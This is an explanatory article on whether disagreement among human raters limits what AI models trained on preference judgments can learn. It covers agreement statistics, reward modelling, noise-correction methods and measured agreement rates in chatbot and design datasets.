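# Does disagreement among raters limit what AI can learn from subjective judgments?

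## The claim that disagreement caps learning, and how agreement is measured

Developers train chatbots, image generators and similar AI systems largely on people's opinions of what the systems produce. A rater (many papers say "annotator" or "labeller") reads a request and two answers to it and records which answer is better. Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines a set of judgments on two answers to the request "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer ran to 356 words and listed factors to consider, starting with style. The other said, in effect, that it depends on personal preference, and took 53 words. Raters split over the pair. Without misreading anything, a rater who wants help choosing could reasonably prefer the long answer, and one who thinks the question deserved two sentences could reasonably prefer the short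 one.

Many researchers hold that disagreement among raters limits what a model can learn. Put most simply, if two raters agree 70% of the time, no model can score above 70%. They reason that if a developer tests a model against one rater's choices between pairs of texts, a second careful person following the same instructions would match that rater on 70 pairs in 100. On the other 30, the "correct" choice depends on whose opinion the developer happened to record, which can't be determined from the two texts. It therefore seems odd to expect a model to match the first rater more often than the second person did.

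### Where the claim comes from

The claim that disagreement caps learning is at least three decades old, but its origin is unclear. For *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) and a professional search service separately looked for the paper that established it. Neither found one, and none of the papers that asserted the claim cited a source for it.

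They did find six explicit statements. The earliest is in a 1992 paper by Gale, Church and Yarowsky, which estimated how well a program could pick out the intended sense of an ambiguous word. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote in 2007 of an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier", while the 1992 paper and a 2010 handbook chapter by Resnik and Lin put the limit on our ability to *measure* performance. The latter claim is weaker, because it allows that a system could be better than anyone can demonstrate with the available labels.

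The stronger wording is the one that spread. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes it as the claim that a system's agreement with a rater cannot be higher than the agreement between two raters. The paper lists 15 papers from 2017 to 2021 that make this claim or a similar one, including one of Richie's own, along with lectures at Pittsburgh, Edinburgh and the City University of New York, and slides by the textbook authors Jurafsky and Martin. The claim has also influenced test design. In 2015 Hill, Reichart and Korhonen built a new test of word similarity, partly because programs had reached the supposed ceiling on the old ones.

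Richie and colleagues suspected that the claim has lasted for several reasons. It makes a model that has reached the agreement rate look as good as any model could be. Most older models did fall short of that rate. Agreement and model performance also tend to rise and fall together, which can make it look as if agreement limits performance. Some writers may have meant only that low agreement predicts low performance, but Richie and colleagues concluded from their reading of the literature that most meant a strict limit.

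Recent work still makes this claim, sometimes with a figure close to the same 70%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare pairs of long research reports written by AI. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats that number as "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.68%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous cases rather than from the model. *UrbanAlign* (2026) treats a task as solved once a system matches human agreement. Its system judged which of two street scenes looks safer with 81.8% accuracy, while two halves of the human voters agreed with each other 81.6% of the time. The paper suggests that this category is "fully solved within the noise margin".

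### Why it matters for the pace of AI

The claim also bears on a wider argument about which abilities AI will acquire quickly. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking a solution takes only seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions by quality. Sudoku has most of these properties. Karpathy similarly argued in *Verifiability*, in November 2025, that AI progresses rapidly on tasks with an automatic reward and lags on creative and strategic work.

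Feedback on design and writing is fairly quick to get, but people disagree about what is good. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-made posters, logos and similar work, and advised them to spend about two minutes on each evaluation. A company can buy many opinions at that speed, but more opinions won't make people agree on what a good poster is, so the task fails Wei's first condition and probably his fourth.

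Neither Wei nor Karpathy claims there is a ceiling, however. Wei's law concerns how *easy* training is. If disagreement only makes training harder, progress in contested fields will be slower and more expensive, but a developer can sometimes make up for the difficulty by collecting more judgments. If the ceiling claim is right, progress will stop once a model reaches the rate at which raters agree, and more judgments will not help.

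### How opinions become a training signal

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request and a record of which one a rater preferred. Developers commonly use many of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a given request. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs.

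A pair records only a winner, so the developer needs a rule that connects winners to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The chance that a rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−1), about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If the scores imply a 73% chance for A, the penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice) is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training narrows or reverses the gap.

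Suppose 100 raters see the two necklace answers and 70 choose the long one. The gap that fits these votes best is the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The reward model therefore scores the long answer modestly higher, regardless of why 30 people chose the other one. Developers often discard even the size of the split. Zhang and colleagues note that it is standard to combine several raters' labels by majority vote, so training treats a 70–30 pair the same as a 100–0 pair. The panel's consensus is its majority vote, or its mean score where raters give scores.

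### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each of the two raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

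This example shows how much the correction can matter. Two raters mark 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable, first in a mixed batch and then in one where nearly every answer is acceptable.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly acceptable batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say acceptable | 40 | 78 |
| Both say unacceptable | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first says acceptable | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says acceptable | 10 | 10 |
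| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the mixed batch, each rater says "acceptable" 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the other batch, each rater says "acceptable" 88 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.05. Two people who said "acceptable" at random 88% of the time, without reading the answers, would have agreed nearly as often. The raters both objected to only two of the 22 answers that at least one of them found unacceptable.

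Kappa also has problems. Boguslav and Cohen say that authors rarely report how they calculated chance agreement, and that kappa becomes unstable once chance agreement passes about 0.5. For example, moving two answers in the table's second batch from "both acceptable" to "both unacceptable" would leave percent agreement at 80% but more than triple kappa, to 0.17.

The correction for chance is usually less severe for preference pairs. If the two answers appear in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is percent agreement on another scale. The 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues report becomes (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428, which is the value they give for Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. So "71% agreement" and "a kappa of 0.43" can describe the same ratings, although the first sounds much better.

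Krippendorff's alpha handles messier data: any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. It works from disagreement,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement that raters show on the same item and D_e is the average to expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the items. On a 1-to-7 scale a researcher might count disagreement as the squared difference, so that a 4 against a 5 costs 1 and a 1 against a 7 costs 36. If the observed average is 1.5 and the expected average 3, alpha is 0.5. As with kappa, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

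### What it would mean to exceed the raters

Boguslav and Cohen collected 20 systems with reported scores above the raters' agreement, and Richie and colleagues later tested the claim in simulations. The 20 cases are uneven as evidence. Most compare agreement with a system's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. F1 equals kappa only when chance agreement is near zero. One system detects lies in recordings of real trials, where the truth does not depend on what raters think. "Better than the raters" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

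A model might exceed the ceiling by agreeing with individual raters more often than they agree with each other. Richie and colleagues state the ceiling in this sense, which is also the sense in which "70% agreement, so 70% at most" compares two measures of the same kind.

A model might also come closer to the consensus than a typical rater does. The model is then scored against the panel's majority or average, so the human figure for comparison should be how well a single rater matches that same target. In the study by Lv and colleagues, the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If three experts voted on each pair, two of the three were in the majority on the rest, so an expert picked at random matched the majority about 86% of the time. This slightly overstates the expert's agreement, because the expert's own vote helped to make the majority. Lv and colleagues scored their model against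 majority labels but set the ceiling at 71.4%, the rate at which two individual experts agreed. The model's 65.68% is about 6 points below that ceiling, but about 20 points below the 86% at which a single expert matched the majority.

Other papers distinguish more carefully between kinds of agreement. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models rate scientific figures, reports that two human raters land within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while a model lands within one point of the *mean* human score 93.4% of the time. It warns that these are different quantities. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines separate targets for predicting one randomly drawn rater, the majority vote, and the whole spread of opinion.

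A model may be able to exceed even a limit set against the consensus. Zhu and colleagues found that a single designer matched the majority of a five-person panel on 74.1% of pairs. They call this the natural upper bound for a model that imitates the panel, but say that a model above it would be committing more confidently where the average designer wavers. They compute a second limit, 76.7%, for a model that is right on every clear majority and guesses on 3–2 splits. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024) likewise takes one person's correlation with the pooled ratings as an upper bound and adds that models may exceed it, because the bound is only an estimate. *Rho-Perfect* (2026) makes the weaker point that noise in ratings keeps any model's correlation with them below 1, which does not mean that the limit is the rate at which raters agree.

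A third possibility is that a model produces posters or stories that raters prefer to those of human experts. The natural measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the model's output. Calculating a win rate doesn't involve an agreement rate. Showing that a story can only be so good because raters agree 70% of the time therefore requires a further argument, which the usual statement of the ceiling leaves out.

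Last, a model might be right where the consensus is wrong, judged by some outside standard. A patient's recovery can show that most raters preferred the worse medical advice. There is no obvious equivalent for the necklace. *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* (2023) separates a model's accuracy against the true label, which may be unobserved, from its agreement with the raters' combined label, and notes that many earlier benchmarks confounded the two.

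### What lies behind a split vote

Which of these is possible may depend on why raters differ, and an agreement rate does not show that. In the 70–30 vote on the necklace answers, all 100 raters might lean mildly towards the long answer, so that each would pick it seven times in ten if asked afresh. Or 70 might firmly want detail and 30 firmly want brevity. Percent agreement is the same in both cases. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that designers can show similar overall disagreement whether it comes from random ratings, a weak shared preference plus each rater's noise, or camps with consistent but incompatible tastes.

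Random error is a rater's departure from their own settled view, through haste, fatigue or a misclick. It is independent from one rater to the next, so it averages out over a large panel. A difference of taste is a disagreement between raters who each judge consistently, so a larger panel only measures it more precisely. One way to tell the two apart is self-agreement, which is how often a rater repeats a judgment when shown the same item again. Random error lowers self-agreement, while a difference of taste does not affect it.

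Shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, as when few of them check a false statement in a long, confident answer. Averaging the ratings does not remove the error, even if a few raters notice it. Because shared error tends to raise the agreement rate, a panel can look most reliable on the questions it gets wrong. Finding the mistake requires a standard other than the raters' own votes.

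## What can be learned when disagreement is random error

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, that raters can usually tell which, and that they disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes. The rate at which raters agree with each other then understates how well a model can do. Two raters can disagree because either one made a mistake, while a model that always picks the better answer disagrees with a rater only when the rater makes a mistake.

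### From an agreement rate to the best possible score

A short calculation gives the size of the difference. Take one pair of answers, and let p be the share of all potential raters who would choose the first answer. Two raters drawn at random agree if both choose the first answer, which has probability p², or both choose the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate over a whole test is therefore

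A = mean of [p² + (1 − p)²].

A model has to commit to one answer per pair. If the test scores it against one randomly drawn rater, it does best by picking whichever answer more raters favour. It then matches the rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the best possible score is

M = mean of max(p, 1 − p).

Inoshita takes the same quantity to be the exact limit on how well a model can predict a random rater. If 80% of raters make the same choice on a pair, two random raters agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, while the best model matches a random rater with probability 0.80.

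M is never below A. If m is the larger of p and 1 − p, two raters agree with probability m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m). Since 1 − m is at most m, replacing the last factor with m can only raise the total, which becomes exactly m, so the probability of agreement is at most m. The two quantities are equal only when raters are unanimous (m = 1) or evenly split (m = 1/2).

There is also an upper limit. For a single pair, twice the agreement probability minus 1 equals (2m − 1)². The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so over the whole test 2A − 1 is at least (2M − 1)². Rearranging gives

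A ≤ M ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The popular claim sets the ceiling at A, which is the lowest value the ceiling can take.

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. The best possible score then lies between 0.73 and 0.84. It is 0.84 if every pair is equally hard and 84% of raters choose the better answer each time, because two raters then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. It is 0.73 if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and toss coins on the other 54%. In that case two raters agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the rest, and so do a rater and the best possible model. The claim then holds exactly, because there is nothing to learn from the coin-toss pairs.

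Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement as an upper bound, but that figure is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 71.4% to 82.7% for a model scored against one of their experts.

### What the agreement rate leaves open

Some researchers use an assumption to pick a point in this range. For *TripScore*, a test of AI travel planning, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 203 travel experts to judge 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts on each pair. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time on average. Assuming that every judgment carries the same risk of error, the researchers calculate that an expert identifies the better itinerary 83.9% of the time. As a check, they use the same assumption to predict that all three experts would agree 59.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 59.0%.

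The match is weak evidence that the pairs were equally hard. When three people choose between two options, they split either 3–0 or 2–1. All three pairings of raters agree in a 3–0 vote, and one of the three agrees in a 2–1 vote. If A is the share of pairings that agree, the share of unanimous votes must therefore be (3A − 1)/2, which is 57.5% here whether the pairs are all moderately hard or a mixture of obvious and impossible ones. The experts' figure differs slightly because the calculation allows for a third response besides the two itineraries.

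More raters per pair help separate the two cases. In the example with 73% agreement, all five raters on a panel would agree on about 42% of pairs if every pair were equally hard, and on about 49% if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous ones and coin tosses.

Small panels also make raters look more united than they are. Zhu and colleagues calculated their 74.1% limit as the average share of five designers who voted with the majority. Five people tossing coins would average 68.75% on that measure, because at least three of the five must always agree. If the same share of designers in general preferred the more popular design in every pair, a 74.1% limit would put that share at only about 69%.

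The uncertainty is greater with fewer raters. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled by emotion, with about 3.4 raters per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven categories and estimated the lowest error rate that any model could reach. The estimate was 25.8% from the raw votes and 39.1% from a method that corrects for small samples. A publicly available model had an error rate of 38.8%, so depending on the estimate, it was either well short of the limit or already at it. The only conclusion that held up in all the paper's checks was that at least about a third of that model's errors were unavoidable.

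However, if each rater sees each pair only once, adding more raters will not separate random error from a difference of taste. An 84–16 vote gives the same A and M whether raters share one view and err 16% of the time or belong to two camps that never err. The cases differ only in how often raters would agree with themselves if they judged the same pair twice, which is about 73% in the first case and 100% in the second. The best model scores 84% in both. If the disagreement is random error, the model has picked the better answer every time, but if there are two camps, it has given 16% of people the answer they like less.

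### Simulated raters

Richie and colleagues tested the ceiling claim with simulated raters. Each item had a single numerical feature, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two raters sorted items into two classes, each assigning an item to the positive class with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). Because both raters used the same probabilities, they disagreed only by chance, most often when x was near zero. Each rater labelled a different half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that estimates such probabilities, to the training labels. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

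The model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other. Its average F1 score was 0.67 against a rater, and the average between raters was 0.58. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the raters. Since the two classes were about equally common, those kappas correspond to roughly 67% and 58% agreement. When raters agree 58% of the time, the best possible score under the formula above is between 58% and 70%, so the simulated model, at 67%, came fairly close to the top of the range.

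Because the two simulated raters behaved identically, the results also apply to one person labelling the test items twice. A model can therefore agree with a rater more often than that rater agrees with their own earlier judgments.

The model did this with only one noisy label per training item. A logistic regression on one feature cannot memorise 1,000 labels. It has to fit a smooth curve, so errors in opposite directions on similar items tend to cancel. A program that copied the label of the most similar training item would repeat one person's noisy choice, so even with unlimited data it would match a rater only at rate A. The ceiling claim is therefore accurate for a model that copies individual labels. If the program instead took a majority vote over many similar items, its score would rise towards M.

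In further simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how noisy the raters were, gave the two raters different thresholds for the positive class, and let the raters use an extra feature the model could not see. They also tested a version of the model whose own choices were noisy. The model won in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds widened its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

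Seven of the eight losses involved the noisy version of the model. The ordinary version lost only once in 27 combinations, when the raters had identical thresholds, made few random errors and relied heavily on the hidden feature. All eight losses occurred when the model lacked information that the raters used. This is consistent with the mathematics, because M is the score of the best possible model and a real one may score much lower. For example, a model that reads only the text of a poster may never match designers who can see its layout, however well the designers agree.

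These simulations refute the claim that no model can ever exceed the raters' agreement, though they are far simpler than judging an essay, and Richie and colleagues concede that their results may seem obvious. How often real models exceed that agreement depends on how much they miss of what raters respond to.

### Pooling several raters

A developer can also reduce random error directly by asking several people about each pair. Suppose five raters are each right 84% of the time and make errors independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The probability is 0.418 that all five are right, 0.398 that exactly four are, and 0.152 that exactly three are. These add up to 0.968, so the majority is right about 97% of the time.

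The Marquis de Condorcet described the general result in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But close calls require many raters. If each rater is right only 55% of the time, a majority of five is right about 59% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 270 raters.

Pooling also changes the highest score a model can get on a test. The table compares the two extreme cases from earlier, both with 73% agreement between raters.

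| How often the best possible model matches | Every pair equally hard | 46% unanimous, 54% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 84% | 73% |
| The majority of three raters | 93% | 73% |
| The majority of five raters | 97% | 73% |

When all the disagreement is random error, adding raters raises the apparent ceiling on what AI can learn, unless the raters are choosing their answers at random, in which case adding more has no effect.

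Treating majority-vote labels as if they were only as accurate as a single rater can distort a correction for noisy labels. Qu and colleagues built a scoring system that matched the experts' majority choice on 60.29% of pairs. They estimated that it would have matched the truly better itinerary 68.9% of the time, assuming the labels were 83.9% accurate. But 83.9% was their estimate for a single expert, and each label was the majority vote of three. On the paper's own assumptions, such a majority would be right well over 90% of the time, which lowers the corrected score to about 62%.

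### Weighting raters without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Weighting the votes by accuracy would be better, but the developer doesn't have the right answers to measure accuracy against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating accuracy without them. It applies the method to patient records, where doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

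Their method can begin by treating the majority answer on each item as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each rater makes each type of mistake, and uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example in which the method overturns a majority. Three raters decide which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Sense 1 is correct in 20% of sentences and sense 2 in 80%. Two raters choose sense 1 and the other chooses sense 2. The method has estimated how often each rater makes these choices:

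| Rater's choice | Probability if sense 1 is correct | Probability if sense 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses sense 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 chooses sense 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 chooses sense 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column together, and then by the frequency of the sense, gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for sense 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for sense 2. Sense 2 therefore has a probability of 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, even though two of the three raters chose sense 1. This is partly because sense 2 is more common, but its probability would still be 66% if the senses were equally common. The other reason is that raters 1 and 2 often choose sense 1 by mistake and rater 3 rarely misses it.

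The method gives no weight to a rater who answers without looking at the items. It can learn from a rater who is always wrong by reversing that person's answers, but it fails if too many raters are like this.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to 45 words, with labels from up to 25 online workers per sentence. The online labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability of being correct, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly.

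That confidence assumes that each item has one true answer and that raters err independently given that answer. If raters instead differ in taste, the method treats a consistent minority as people who make many mistakes.

### The cost of random label errors

Developers often collect one judgment per pair of answers and rely on the model to average them. Suppose random slips reverse a share ε of the recorded winners. If p is the share of error-free judgments that would favour an answer, the recorded share becomes p + (1 − 2p)ε, a formula that *ROPO* (2024) derives for chatbots trained directly on preference pairs. As long as ε is below one half, the same answer still wins, but its lead shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its error-free size.

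A smaller lead takes more data to detect. The random variation in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of judgments, so a lead half as large requires four times as many. To make up for random errors, a developer therefore needs about

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many comparisons. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reaches the same factor for a training method that corrects for reversed labels, one of several such methods that a later section describes. With an error rate of 16%, the factor is 1 / 0.68², or about 2.2. A developer who would have needed 10,000 error-free comparisons needs about 22,000 noisy ones.

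The number of comparisons needed rises as agreement falls. If every judgment has the same error rate ε and two raters agree with probability A, then (1 − 2ε)² equals 2A − 1, which is also the value of kappa when each answer position wins half the time. Learning from these judgments takes 1/kappa times as many comparisons as learning from error-free ones. Under these assumptions, the kappa of 0.428 that Lv and colleagues report would mean collecting 2.3 times as many comparisons, and agreement of 55% would mean collecting ten times as many. At 50% agreement, the labels contain no information, so collecting more would not help.

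When disagreement is random error, low agreement means a model needs more training data, but it does not limit what the model can eventually learn unless agreement falls to the level of chance. This result assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If raters pick the wrong winner more than half the time on some recognisable type of pair, a model trained on more data will learn the wrong answer for that type.

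### Where averaging stops helping

Averaging does not remove errors that raters share, and how much error remains depends on how closely the raters' errors are related. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error, and let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors. The error in the average score of n raters then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n.

Adding raters shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. Suppose raters mark essays out of 10, with a typical error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Averaging five raters reduces the typical error to about 1.3 points. Averaging a hundred reduces it to just over 1 point, and no number of raters will bring it below 1. If the errors were independent, a hundred raters would reduce it to 0.2.

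The same formula can be written as a number of effective votes. A panel of n raters is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, no panel is worth more than four independent raters.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human raters. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models like them could not have raised that number above about 2.6.

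A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%. When raters make the same mistakes, the method can count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

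A panel of judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to check labels for online shopping, combined 21 judges made by giving different prompts to several models. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same family of models (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

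Human raters were more independent in Kohli's comparison. Across three datasets, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. However, the comparison favours people because it counts whatever most of the 100 raters chose as correct, even if that answer is wrong.

### Testing whether a model is better than its raters

If random error is the main problem, a model could be right more often than the people who trained it. This is hard to show without an answer key. *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* describes a method that uses only agreement rates to put an upper limit on the average rater's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the raters' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

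The agreement rate limits how accurate raters can be, because two raters who are both right must agree. If raters are right independently, or tend to be right on the same items, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Average accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement rate. If raters agree 73% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 85%.

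The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the raters' pooled labels, assuming that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, the model matches a wrong label no more often than it is marked wrong for a right answer. If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, a model would have to match the pooled labels on more than 85% of items to pass the test.

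To check their assumptions on a task with known answers, the researchers asked ten online workers to find the most common colour or shape in images containing 20 to 40 objects. Raters were indeed slightly more likely to be right when another rater was right (85.0% against 83.6% overall for colours, and 58.6% against 54.2% for shapes). Where the human labels were wrong, two image-recognition models were both right every time for colours. For shapes, one was right 57.9% of the time and the other 89.5%.

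They then applied the method to published language models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average rater's accuracy was at most about 88% to 90%, depending on the version of the formula. A 2020 model called SemBERT matched the pooled labels 91.9% of the time, so the confidence that it was better than the average rater was above 99.9%. For sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the best model scored 97.1% against a limit of 94% to 96% for raters, but the confidence was only 62% because the test was smaller. With five grades of sentiment, no model exceeded the raters' limit.

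The weak point is the assumption that, when there are only two options, the model is right on at least half of the items that the panel gets wrong. The image-recognition models met that condition, but they had learned from computer-generated pictures, not from the workers' votes. A model trained on human judgments may have learned the raters' shared errors. It would then match the panel most closely where the panel is wrong, and the test could certify it as better than the people whose mistakes it repeats. The researchers recommend checking the assumption against a small set of known correct answers, which is feasible to collect for counting shapes but much harder for judging essays.

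## Measured agreement on chatbot answers, writing, design and advice

When two raters pick the better of two AI outputs, they usually agree on 60% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The studies behind this range are hard to compare because they handled ties differently, chose easier or harder pairs, and sometimes discarded the ratings that disagreed. Such choices can make the same set of votes yield either 63% or 81% agreement.

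### The early figures for chatbots

Agreement looked poor in one of the first attempts to train language models on preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four short texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The outside raters they hired agreed with them only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the sentiment of a text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reduced the choice to two summaries of a Reddit post and used closely trained raters, who agreed with each other 72% of the time.

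*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank four to nine answers to each request. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

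Two other early figures are lower, but neither measures agreement between two ordinary raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on about 320 pairs that the researchers suspected were harder than usual. Anthropic had let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

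In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), one crowdworker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. By the reasoning in the previous section, two individual raters would have agreed between 62% and 66% of the time. To choose the crowdworkers, the researchers tested 34 people and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions. The raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, the highest of the early figures, but that rate excludes all ties.

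### Newer collections

More recent datasets often have several ratings per item. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs of chatbot answers in Chinese. Any two of the students agreed 77% to 80% of the time, even though they could call a tie. The answers in the dataset came from 65 models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest, so many pairs probably contained one weak answer and one strong one.

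In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations and collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when the votes spread evenly across the options. Entropy was high on average, and on some pairs every option drew nearly equal support.

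Raters also disagree a good deal when they score answers one at a time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot answers on how well the assistant supported the user's agency, with about five ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32. It would probably be lower between two individual workers.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the published dataset. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. However, the researchers calculated the kappa after removing the ratings that agreed least with the others.

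### Design and professional work

The most detailed figures for design come from *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), in which 20 people each compared the same 600 pairs of AI-made phone screens. Two raters agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time, with an alpha of 0.25. When the strength of the preference also had to match, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.10. Part of the drop came from raters using the scale differently, as one called a screen "much better" in fewer than 1% of comparisons and another did so in 94%.

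It is unclear how expert these raters were. The 2025 paper describes them as professional designers with at least a year of experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports identical agreement figures, apparently from the same data, but describes raters ranging from students who had taken one introductory course to people with design-related jobs. The 62.4% is therefore weak evidence about how much professional designers disagree.

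Having twenty votes per pair helps to locate the ceiling for a model that predicts one rater's choices. The agreement rate of 62.4% alone is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 62.4% to 74.9%. In the 2026 paper, raters matched the majority on 77.7% of their strong choices and 66.9% of their weak ones, and about a quarter of choices were strong. The weighted average is 69.5%, which slightly overestimates the ceiling because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. So the best possible model could beat the agreement rate here by at most about seven points.

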